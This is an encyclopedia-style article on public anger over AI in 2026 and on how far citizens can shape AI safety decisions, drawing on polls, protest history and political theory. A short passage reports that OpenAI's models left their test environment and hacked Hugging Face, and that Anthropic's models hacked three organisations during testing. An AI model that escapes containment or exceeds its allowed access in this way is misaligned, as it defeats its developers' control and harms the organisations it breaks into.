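# Public Anger over AI Harms and Democratic Input on AI Safety

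## Public anger over AI and who decides on safety measures

Public input on AI safety is the role that people who are neither officials nor experts play in deciding how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. These decisions cover safety measures such as tests before a model's release, limits on training, duties to report incidents and rules on who pays for damage. For years, the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier developers, settled most of these matters themselves or with a few government departments, and few outsiders took notice. Many did in 2026, when Americans marched against data centres, signed petitions and voted out officials, and candidates in the November midterm elections campaigned on AI. Whether this makes AI safer depends partly on what people are angry about and partly on who has the power to act on that anger.

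### What people are angry about

The public's grievances over AI have little in common beyond the technology. One is harm to minors. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, sued its maker, OpenAI. Another is deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images or recordings of real people. By August 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI was suing Minnesota over the state's law against deepfakes, with support from the US Justice Department. A New Republic opinion piece hostile to the industry described the suit as claiming a free-speech right to generate fake nude images of people without their consent.

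AI companies' own forecasts have contributed a good deal to fear for jobs. Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier developer Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. He has since conceded that this overstated the damage. Measured losses are small so far. GZERO Media's *Welcome to the new digital divide* (2026) cites Stanford research showing that employment fell by 0.2% in the occupations most exposed to AI in the year to June 2026 and grew by 0.6% in the least exposed. But an average over all ages is little reassurance to people looking for a first job, and much of the anger comes from them.

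Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, have drawn the largest organised opposition. Protesters across the United States demonstrated against them on 18 July 2026. That month New York imposed a one-year moratorium on permits for large data centres, a few weeks after voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres outright. In Utah, state senate president J. Stuart Adams lost a Republican primary in June over a planned complex on 40,000 acres of rural land.

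On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security failure that bore directly on whether developers can control what they build. During an evaluation, two of its models left their closed test environment, connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and that the company had paused its testing to strengthen the containment. A week after the disclosure, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of slowing frontier AI development.

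### What the polls measure

Only one of the major polls asks about anger by name, and it covers only young people. Between 24 February and 4 March 2026, Gallup asked more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29 how far they agreed with each of five endings to the sentence "Artificial intelligence makes me …". Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports that 31% agreed or strongly agreed that it made them angry, nine points more than a year before. Excitement fell from 36% to 22% and hopefulness from 27% to 18%. Curiosity, at 49%, and anxiety, at 42%, were still more common than anger.

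Anger also varied with how often young people used AI, with 59% of those who never use it saying it made them angry, compared with 18% of daily users. Daily users were about as angry as they had been in 2025, so the increase came from people who use AI less. The survey cannot show whether using AI makes people less angry or whether angry people avoid it. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggested that worsening prospects for entry-level workers may explain the increase.

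*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of adults from 2 to 18 March 2026, in which 71% opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI and 48% of all respondents were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, a figure that has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. When Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons in April, half mentioned the resources the centres consume, including 18% each for water and electricity. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Worry about AI itself accounted for most of the remaining reasons. A vote against a data centre is therefore weak evidence of a view about AI safety.

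The level of opposition is also less certain than Gallup's 71% suggests. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found 61% opposed between 16 June and 19 July, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Gallup and Annenberg polled at almost the same time in the spring, but their results were 22 points apart. Differences in question wording, answer options and samples can all produce such gaps, so the trend within one pollster's series is safer to rely on than any single number.

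The year's most widely repeated figure needs the same care. Public First, a London firm commissioned by Politico, questioned 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026 about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combines these three groups in its headline. According to the Russian news agency Interfax, 15% saw a very small risk, 7% saw none and 15% could not say. People can mean very different things by a "moderate" risk of extinction, and without that group the total is 37%. Still, only 22% saw a very small risk or none. Asked what to do, 48% favoured pausing development and 31% preferred to carry on. The interviews took place during a week of headlines about warnings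 from current and former Anthropic employees, which may have raised the figures.

Many voters who see AI as a danger do not treat it as a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June for the magazine The Argument. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. The poll predates the Hugging Face incident, and later polls show more people wanting the government to act. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put support for more regulation at 66%, up six points from December 2025, with majorities of both parties in favour. More Americans also wanted the president and Congress to make AI a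 priority, though it still ranked behind inflation and the economy.

Other autumn polls had similar results. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast" and 27% "about right". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Hart Research polled 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early-voting states from 26 October to 3 November. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported that 88% of them wanted the party's next presidential candidate to promise a comprehensive AI law in the first year of office. That sample does not represent the whole country, and the figure appeared at an event organised by a group campaigning for regulation.

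Nearly all of this is American. In Ipsos polling that GZERO Media reported in 2026, 64% of respondents across Asia Pacific and 56% in Latin America said that using AI products and services excited them, compared with 29% in North America. The figure in China was 80%. GZERO Media's main explanation is economic. It cites a World Bank estimate that generative AI threatens to automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with more than 14% in rich ones, where more people do office work. The polling method may also explain part of the contrast, since Ipsos interviews online and its samples in several poorer countries are more urban and better educated than the population. Political conditions matter too, since it is very hard to organise opposition to a data centre in China. Even so, a 35-point gap between two regions is too large to attribute to sampling, so "public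 anger over AI" mainly describes rich democracies.

Americans agree on the need for AI rules but not on who should write them. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey that ran from February to March 2026, 52% wanted the federal government to lead, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure. Navigator Research found the most trust in independent experts outside government and industry. Few respondents in the Associated Press survey thought either party had an advantage on the issue. AI companies were trusted least. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 86% wanted the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

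### Who decides now

In practice, AI companies, the least trusted group, make most of the decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that names dangerous capabilities, such as serious help in making a biological weapon, and describes the protections the company plans to have in place once a model reaches them. The company chooses these capability thresholds, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the document. Similarly, after the July incident, OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, and the company picked the outside advisers.

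Those advisers included METR and Redwood Research, two independent evaluators that test developers' models or check their safety claims. Such evaluators know far more than the public does, and they can embarrass a developer. But they generally see only what the developer agrees to show them, and they have no power to stop a release.

Governments can do more, and the European Commission has the firmest legal footing. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test models, restrict their sale and fine the companies. In the United States, the states have moved first. A California law of September 2025 required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, and New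 York passed a similar law a few months later. State rules are not always stable, though. Minnesota has had to defend its deepfake law in court, and Colorado repealed and replaced its AI law (Rose 2026, *Toward Representative AI Governance*).

National governments act less predictably. Earlier in 2026 the US government cited national security to block the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Straits Times reported that both companies complied voluntarily until the government reversed the orders. No standing rule required those models to pass a test, and in September Senator Chris Van Hollen was still calling for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. China requires a security assessment before a company offers many kinds of generative AI service to the public.

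According to Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders complained in September 2026 that the public has had "virtually no input" into any of this. That is close to true for frontier models. Citizens elect legislators and can sue after an injury, as Raine's parents did. California's emergency office must accept incident reports from the public as well as from companies. In the EU, anyone can complain to a national authority about an AI system that breaks the rules, but for general-purpose models the Act gives the businesses that build on them, and not the people who use them, an express right to complain. None of these routes gives ordinary people a say in where a developer sets its thresholds or whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

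The public has much more power over data centres than over AI models. A data centre needs land, permits and electricity, so its owner needs the consent of local officials, whereas a new model doesn't need a town council's approval. Residents can speak at hearings, vote the officials out at the next election and, in some places, vote on the project itself. This difference probably helps explain why so much of the protest in 2026 focused on construction sites, although responses to Gallup's polling on water and electricity show that opponents had plenty of local reasons too.

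### How much say: four strengths of input

Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" is the standard tool for comparing forms of participation. Arnstein had advised the US housing department on citizen involvement in its programme for poor city districts, and had seen officials use the word "participation" for very different things. The ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are attempts to manage citizens while pretending to involve them. Arnstein grouped the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism because citizens may hear and speak but cannot make anyone act. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens a growing share of the decision. Arnstein argued that participation is an empty exercise for the powerless unless it redistributes power. She admitted that eight rungs were a simplification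 and that real programmes might need 150.

Four levels of public input are enough to distinguish the cases that matter for AI safety. The weakest is being informed, which means that people get the facts in time and in a form they can use. Published safety frameworks fall at this level, as does the technical report that OpenAI promised on the July incident. Being heard means that a company or authority also asks for and receives people's views, but has no duty to act on them. Such input is usually kept separate from decisions. Rose, who formerly worked on governance at Meta, writes that many of the public exercises that followed ChatGPT's release were treated as "nice to have" and easily kept apart from the real decisions.

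A right to a reasoned answer is a stronger form of input. The authority can still refuse, but it must state publicly what it did with each main proposal and why. Arnstein's ladder has no rung for this. The nearest is placation, where citizens advise and officials keep the right to judge the advice. A duty to answer makes refusal harder, because critics, journalists and sometimes courts can attack the reasons. US federal agencies have a version of this duty when they make rules. They must respond to significant public comments, and a judge can strike down a rule if they do not. The strongest form of input is a public decision that binds the authority, as the Monterey Park vote did.

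Arnstein ranked forms of public participation by how much power they gave citizens, and she considered more power better. Her ranking doesn't measure how informed or representative the participants are. Voters in a binding referendum may have heard only advertising, while residents chosen by lottery may spend weeks questioning experts and still have only the right to be heard.

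## How anger becomes political pressure and what it does to judgement

Most harms never reach politics. In 1980 William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described how an injury becomes a dispute in three steps, which they called naming, blaming and claiming. The injured person must notice the harm, decide that someone else is at fault and ask for a remedy. Many people don't complete all three steps. Adam Raine's parents did when they sued OpenAI, but a graduate whose job applications all fail may never learn whether AI had anything to do with it.

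AI makes it unusually hard to know whom to blame. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy West Point, calls this an "accountability gap". For example, an automated system replaces a worker whom no executive singled out, or an algorithm that strangers designed months earlier rejects a benefits claim. People then tend to blame whoever is visible, such as a chief executive or the councillor who backed a local data centre. Company leaders have made themselves easier to blame. They warn of dire consequences from their products and go ahead anyway, as the Bloomberg columnist Wooldridge (2026) pointed out in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*.

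Blame creates political pressure only while enough people are paying attention. In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs called the usual pattern the issue-attention cycle. At first a problem worries experts while the public hardly notices it. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who also become confident that society can fix the problem if it tries. Their enthusiasm cools once they learn what a remedy would cost, particularly if they benefit from the cause of the problem, as drivers benefit from the cars that pollute their air. They get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over the news. The agencies and programmes that governments set up at the height of interest usually outlive it, so Downs didn't think the effort was wasted. Timing therefore matters for AI safety, because a testing body created while people are angry can keep working after they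 lose interest, but a promise to consult them in two years may come due when they are no longer paying attention.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the events that set off such cycles, including earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In *After Disaster* (1997) he defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn of almost simultaneously. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for well over a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Birkland found that an event's political effect depends heavily on whether an organised group is ready to use it. Environmental groups took up oil spills, but there was no comparable lobby for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed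 relief after them.

Downs and Birkland explain when the public notices a danger. "Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, examines whether the public judges the danger correctly. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. When a vivid case is in the news, more people come to believe the danger is serious and say so, which keeps it in the news. Some join in because they know little and reasonably treat other people's concern as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet because doubting can look callous. Activists, companies and politicians can start the process deliberately, and Kuran and Sunstein called such people "availability entrepreneurs".

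One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases was Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. After a CBS television report linked it to cancer in February 1989, apple sales fell, and the manufacturer withdrew it from food use within months. Kuran and Sunstein thought the reaction was far out of proportion to the evidence, although the US Environmental Protection Agency continued to regard Alar as a probable carcinogen. They wanted expert review to carry more weight in Congress and the agencies, so that a wave of public concern could not decide policy alone.

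### Anger, risk and participation

Anger also affects how individuals judge risk, and its effects differ from those of fear. "Fear, Anger, and Risk" (2001), by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner, reported four studies. Given a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, people who were generally fearful tended to choose certainty, while people who were generally angry tended to choose the gamble. Lerner and Keltner also induced the emotions by asking students to write about what made them most angry or most afraid. The angry students were then more optimistic than the fearful ones about their chances of experiencing various good and bad events in life. Across the studies, angry people's estimates were more like those of happy people than those of fearful people.

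Lerner and Keltner argue that anger goes with feeling certain about what happened and believing that people can control events, while fear goes with uncertainty and a sense that circumstances are in control. Someone who is sure who caused a harm and that it was avoidable may find the next harm less threatening.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner, Roxana Gonzalez, Deborah Small and Baruch Fischhoff ran a larger experiment with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. They used news material and a writing task to make some participants angry and others afraid. Fear raised people's estimates of the risk from terrorism and the number of precautions they planned, and anger lowered both. Anger also increased support for deporting foreigners without valid visas, while fear increased support for closer ties with Muslim countries.

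On average, respondents put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year at about 20%, a huge overestimate. Angry respondents gave lower estimates, which were closer to the truth. But anger seems to lower estimates whether or not they are too high, so it would make people less accurate about a danger they already underestimate.

The finding has limits. In 2017, Rebecca Ferrer and colleagues, including Lerner, pooled earlier experiments on anger and risk-taking and found that anger made men take more risks but had no reliable effect on women. The experiments also concern terrorism, disease and everyday misfortune, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork, particularly for extinction, which nobody has experienced.

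There is good evidence that anger gets people to act politically. "Election Night's Alright for Fighting" (2011), by Nicholas Valentino, Ted Brader and colleagues, combined a randomised experiment with a national survey from the 2008 election and pooled data from American election surveys between 1980 and 2004. In the experiment, participants recalled things that made them angry, anxious or enthusiastic, then reported how much they intended to take part in politics. All three sources linked anger to participation more strongly than anxiety or enthusiasm. People may not act on the intentions they report, and in surveys political activity may cause anger as well as the reverse, but the experiment and the surveys have different weaknesses and still agree.

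Researchers disagree about how anger affects the information people seek. In a 2008 study, Valentino and colleagues found that anxiety led people to look for political information and learn from it, while anger did not. But Maia Young and colleagues reported in 2011 that angry participants were more likely than sad or neutral ones to choose reading that contradicted their own opinions. They argued that anger makes people want to take on an opponent, which requires knowing what the opponent thinks.

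An angry campaign is therefore good evidence that people want something done, but it doesn't reliably show how large the danger is. If the terrorism results carry over to AI, anger should also lead people to prefer punishing companies for harm already done, through lawsuits and fines, over precautions such as testing before release. Officials also face other emotions. More of the young Americans in Gallup's survey felt anxious about AI than angry, and anxiety would tend to raise their estimates of risk.

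### From the July incident to the November elections

The second half of 2026 offers a chance to follow one risk through the whole process. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, Anthropic announced that its own models had hacked three organisations during testing. Anthropic also paused some evaluations, as the Associated Press reporter Huamani (2026) recalled in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. The two incidents fit most of Birkland's definition of focusing events, since they were sudden and suggested worse to come. But the victims were organisations that few people felt for, and the most prominent call for action, the AI employees' open letter, came from inside the industry.

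On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". He had resigned two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so critics could not easily accuse him of talking up the company's value. By 10 September the post had passed 150 million views, Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune. X counts repeat views, so fewer people saw it, but the post still drew far more views than earlier warnings. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

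Coxon had little new evidence of wrongdoing. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried about what competitive pressure would make companies do next. Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic added weight to his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

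Lichtenberg suggests two reasons why this warning spread when similar ones had not. The first is that the public was already hostile. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers, data centres were not yet a political issue. By September 2026, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity rates. The second is an availability cascade, which might have started for a reason as trivial as which accounts shared the post first. He points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's reach doesn't show that he was more right than Sharma or Hinton. The July incidents may also have contributed, since they happened after Sharma's resignation and before Coxon's. A single case can't show how much each factor contributed.

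Politicians reacted within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Kuran and Sunstein's work helps explain why such remarks matter. For years, politicians who talked about human extinction risked looking foolish, and each prominent figure who does so lowers that risk for others.

It is harder to credit the resignation with the bills. A British bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humanity and escapes human control, reached Parliament the day Coxon posted, so it can't have been a response to him. Three days later, more than 70 parliamentarians urged the prime minister to adopt it, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti runs ControlAI, the campaign group that promoted the bill, and called the outcry a "prime opportunity". In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders had already been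 working on legislation to pause AI development, and he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The resignation drew attention to proposals that campaigners had already prepared, as the Exxon Valdez spill did for oil-spill law.

The post gave ordinary readers less to act on. Forlini complained that Coxon had failed to say what people were supposed to do. Coxon had in fact called on AI companies to coordinate and had suggested a temporary pause in improving their models, but those were requests to the industry. An alarmed reader could do little more than share the post or write to a legislator.

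Public First's poll on extinction began five days after the post, so its results may reflect temporary alarm. The October surveys are better evidence of a lasting change, although the rise in support for regulation since December 2025 also includes any effect of the summer's incidents and the data-centre protests.

By November AI was still a political issue, but it competed with others for attention. After the midterm elections the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge predicted that AI would help define the 2028 presidential race, alongside corruption and the war in Iran. Dario Amodei, one of the chief executives who had called for "pacing" AI development in September, published an outline of legislation that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The British and American bills were still only proposals. Downs's cycle suggests that the hard part is still ahead. Most Americans say they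 would accept slower development, but they haven't yet had to give anything up for it.

### Violence and the safety-valve argument

Some advocates of public input argue that democratic channels help prevent unlawful action, because people who have no lawful way to stop something will eventually try an unlawful one. Two attacks in April 2026 made this argument more urgent. On 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre in his district. Four days later, according to prosecutors, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, then went to OpenAI's headquarters with kerosene and threatened to burn the building and kill those inside. He was carrying a document that called for killing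 AI executives. Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty, and police had announced no arrest in the Gibson case by October.

Both attacks meet the definition of terrorism that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026). But according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), McCabe found no link between the attackers, no organisation behind them and no deaths. He also counted more than 240 AI-equipped licence-plate cameras that vandals had destroyed by early September.

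Counts of anti-AI attacks grow quickly if they include cases in which AI was a minor motive. In May two self-described ecofascists carried out a deadly attack on a mosque in San Diego. Their target was Muslims, but their manifesto also complained about AI-generated junk content, according to elDiarioAR's *El avance sin control de la IA dispara el extremismo antitecnológico*.

*Beyond Misuse* contains the fullest theory behind the safety-valve argument. In this framework, by the political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, violence over a technology becomes more likely when people see it doing concentrated harm, believe the institutions that could help are closed to them, and can identify someone to attack. AI adds to the problem because it spreads faster than courts, regulators and welfare systems can adapt. The Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames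 in three months in 1811, had no institutional remedy. Violence over machinery seems to have receded as regulation and welfare developed, though historians dispute how closely the two were connected. McCabe cites South Africa, where the African National Congress formed an armed wing in 1961, after police fired on protesters at Sharpeville and the government banned the organisation.

Abrams, who researches extremism at George Washington University, suggests in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (2026) that the data centre moratoriums under consideration in 14 states could release some of the pressure.

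The April attacks fit this argument poorly. Indianapolis had a lawful channel, and residents had made their objections known, but the city's development commission approved the rezoning five days before the shooting. Perhaps the opponents needed a process that could stop the project, but any fair process leaves some people on the losing side. A moratorium on data centres would have done little to address Moreno-Gama's concerns if his writings reflect his motive, because he warned in them that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

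A bigger difficulty is that hundreds of millions of people live with the grievances *Beyond Misuse* describes, while the article itself counts "less than a handful" of alleged attackers. It argues that grievance is necessary for such violence but not sufficient. That is reasonable, but nobody can use such common grievances to predict who will attack or to tell whether a new consultation would have stopped them. Most opponents of nuclear power during the Cold War stayed peaceful, although they too thought the technology they faced could kill millions.

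Surveys only partly support the safety-valve idea. *Life events and change in support for political violence in the United States* reports a 2023 national survey by researchers at the University of California, Davis, in which support for political violence had fallen since the previous year for 19.9% of respondents and risen for 14.2%. Those who agreed that "I gave up on politics" were more likely to have become more supportive. That fits the theory, although the same disappointments might have caused both changes. *Views on Democracy and Political Violence in the United States in 2025* reports that the share of Americans who thought violence usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims rose from 32.3% in 2024 to 35.6% in 2025, while the share highly willing to commit it themselves did not change. The UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* lists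 a later paper that found a decrease in support by mid-2026, during months when opposition to AI was growing. A fall in general support for violence doesn't rule out a few attackers, but it is evidence against the idea that anger over AI is pushing large numbers of people towards violence.

Lawful protest doesn't always calm people either. Brookings' *What the No Kings Day protest reveals about support for political violence* reports that support for violence grew among participants in overwhelmingly peaceful demonstrations against President Trump, until the October 2025 round. The crowds may have changed between events, so this doesn't show that marching made anyone more extreme. Armaly and Enders (2024), in *Who Supports Political Violence?*, found that the strongest predictors of support for violence were a sense of being a victim, authoritarianism, populism and white identity. GNET's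 *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), also by Abrams, cites a study linking support for violence among Americans to fear of technology. The role of anger, as distinct from fear, is still unclear.

Governments that respond after an attack also risk teaching people that attacks work. *Beyond Misuse* cites research on the Swing Riots of 1830, in which English farm workers broke threshing machines and delayed their spread in the affected counties. According to The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026), Veilleux-Lepage rejects the idea that regulating AI amounts to giving in, and says technology executives have too often confused the two. He and Mauro Lubrano, the author of a book on anti-technology extremism, also warned against equating organised opposition to data centres with extremism. Abrams reports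 that US law enforcement agencies have nonetheless begun to monitor local opponents of data centres as a possible national security threat. That surveillance discourages people from attending council meetings, and if closed channels contribute to violence, it also makes violence more likely.

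## Arguments for and against giving citizens a direct say over AI safety

People who call for democratic control of AI may mean that officials and companies should listen to citizens, that they should give citizens a reasoned answer, or that citizens should decide. Advocates often treat a good argument for listening to citizens as if it showed that citizens should decide, and opponents use the weaknesses of referendums to dismiss consultation.

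The word "democratise" adds to the confusion because it has several meanings. *Democratising AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, separates democratic governance of AI from three other things companies mean by the word: wider use of AI, wider participation in building it and wider sharing of the profits. These aims can conflict. If the public wants a dangerous model restricted, democratic governance means fewer people get to use it.

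### A test case: the 60-to-90-day wait

A proposal Dario Amodei made in November 2026 helps to distinguish the three claims. He suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future models. The wait would apply to the company's own AI research and is separate from any delay to public release. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* says the wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the libertarian site Freedom Bunker, reports that Amodei wants Congress to require the longer wait and let a qualified agency extend it.

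Part of this decision is technical. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had earlier written of the benefits of "an extra year or two". The estimate could be wrong, since it depends on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but a popular vote would not correct it.

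Whether a four-month wait is worthwhile is partly a question of values, which experiments can't settle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wait reduced the chance of an accident killing 100,000 people by one in 50,000, saving two lives on average. Suppose it also delayed a new medicine, and three people died who would have been saved by it. Anyone who only adds up expected deaths would oppose the wait. Many people would support it anyway, because they think one great disaster is worse than the same number of scattered deaths, or because they judge a company more harshly for deaths it causes than for deaths it fails to prevent.

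Several objections to public involvement are much stronger against citizens judging individual models than against citizens helping to set the rule. Congress would set the length of the wait once, in public, perhaps after months of debate. An agency would then have to decide whether to extend it for each model, often in a hurry and on evidence it couldn't publish.

### Consent and values

Medical researchers need the consent of each person on whom they test a drug. Critics of frontier AI argue that developers are exposing everyone to a risk to which nobody has agreed. Taken literally, this argument would give every person on earth a veto, and no one could run an airline or a power station under such a rule. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable standard, under which people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but society may override it if the exposure is part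 of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Most of us, for example, accept the danger from other people's cars partly because we also travel by road.

Whether frontier AI meets Hansson's standard depends on who gains from it and how large the danger is, and outsiders can't judge either without information from the developers. His standard therefore gives people a strong claim to the facts and to a justification, but it supports a binding vote less strongly. If 51% of voters rejected the wait, the other 49% would bear the risk without having consented to it, just as they do now. A majority that imposed the wait would likewise impose a burden on patients hoping for a faster cure.

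Values are a better reason to involve the public, because expertise does not settle how much risk is worth accepting. Rose suggests that the public define the values and priorities and that experts work out the implementation. In setting the wait, citizens might say how much delay they would accept for how much safety, and specialists would translate that into days and tests. Existing polls can't replace this process. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes that they offer only broad indications of how people would judge a proposal, and "Is AI moving too fast?" is a very different question from "Are four months worth the cost?"

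The division is harder to maintain once the experts start work. An evaluator who decides how many worrying results justify an extension is weighing false alarms against missed dangers, which is a choice about values even if it looks technical. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, argues that circles of experts and interest groups make most such choices about AI, although the choices are political. A duty to give reasons at each stage would cover these later choices, which a single public consultation at the start would not.

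Some critics fear that the majority will impose its values. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley warns against an idea of democracy in which the majority holds the true values and pushes minorities into going along. This is a serious worry about what a chatbot may say on religion, because people could have different chatbots. It matters less for the decision about whether a developer should wait, because the developer either waits or doesn't, and some people will have to live with a choice they dislike either way.

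*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) divides the reasons for preferring democracy to rule by experts into those that depend on results and those that don't. The complaint about consent doesn't depend on results, so evidence that voters are ignorant doesn't refute it. The claim that ordinary people reason well is about results and has to be judged on the evidence.

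### Whether ordinary people judge well

The political theorist Hélène Landemore made the best-known case for the public's judgement in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that many ordinary people thinking together can do better than a few very able people, because they approach a problem in more ways. She draws partly on the social scientist Scott Page, who showed that the squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members' guesses minus the variance of those guesses.

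Suppose three people guess how many days it takes to test a new model properly. They guess 30, 60 and 120, and the right answer is 75. Their average guess is 70, so the group's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 2,025, 225 and 2,025, which average 1,425. Subtracting the variance of the guesses, 1,400, from that average gives the group's squared error of 25. The group did much better than its typical member because the members disagreed and their guesses fell on both sides of the truth.

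Landemore also relies on a 2004 computer simulation by Page and the economist Lu Hong, in which groups of ten simulated problem-solvers with different search habits looked for the highest number on a large ring. Groups chosen at random reached an average of about 94.5 out of 100, while groups of the ten best individuals reached about 92.6, because the best ones searched in similar ways. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem published with the simulation had its conclusion built into its assumptions. The simulated solvers could also recognise a better answer as soon as another solver found it, whereas nobody can check a forecast about self-improving AI that way.

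The diversity argument is therefore strongest when the task is finding dangers that a narrower group has missed. In *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Lin suggests that diverse groups could produce principles that cover more of AI's risks, and more of the people they affect, than tech companies' principles do. This supports hearing citizens and letting them discuss the wait with one another, but it doesn't show that a ballot would choose the right number of days.

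The economist Bryan Caplan argues that the public's mistakes are systematic, so they don't cancel out. *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) starts from Anthony Downs's 1957 argument that people have little reason to learn about the issues because one vote almost never changes an election. Caplan added that a mistaken vote also has almost no consequences for the voter, so people can indulge whatever beliefs they find appealing. He compared the answers of 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists to a 1996 survey on the economy. By his count, the public's errors leaned the same way even after he allowed for differences in income and job security. People saw saving labour as a loss and thought the economy was in worse shape than it was.

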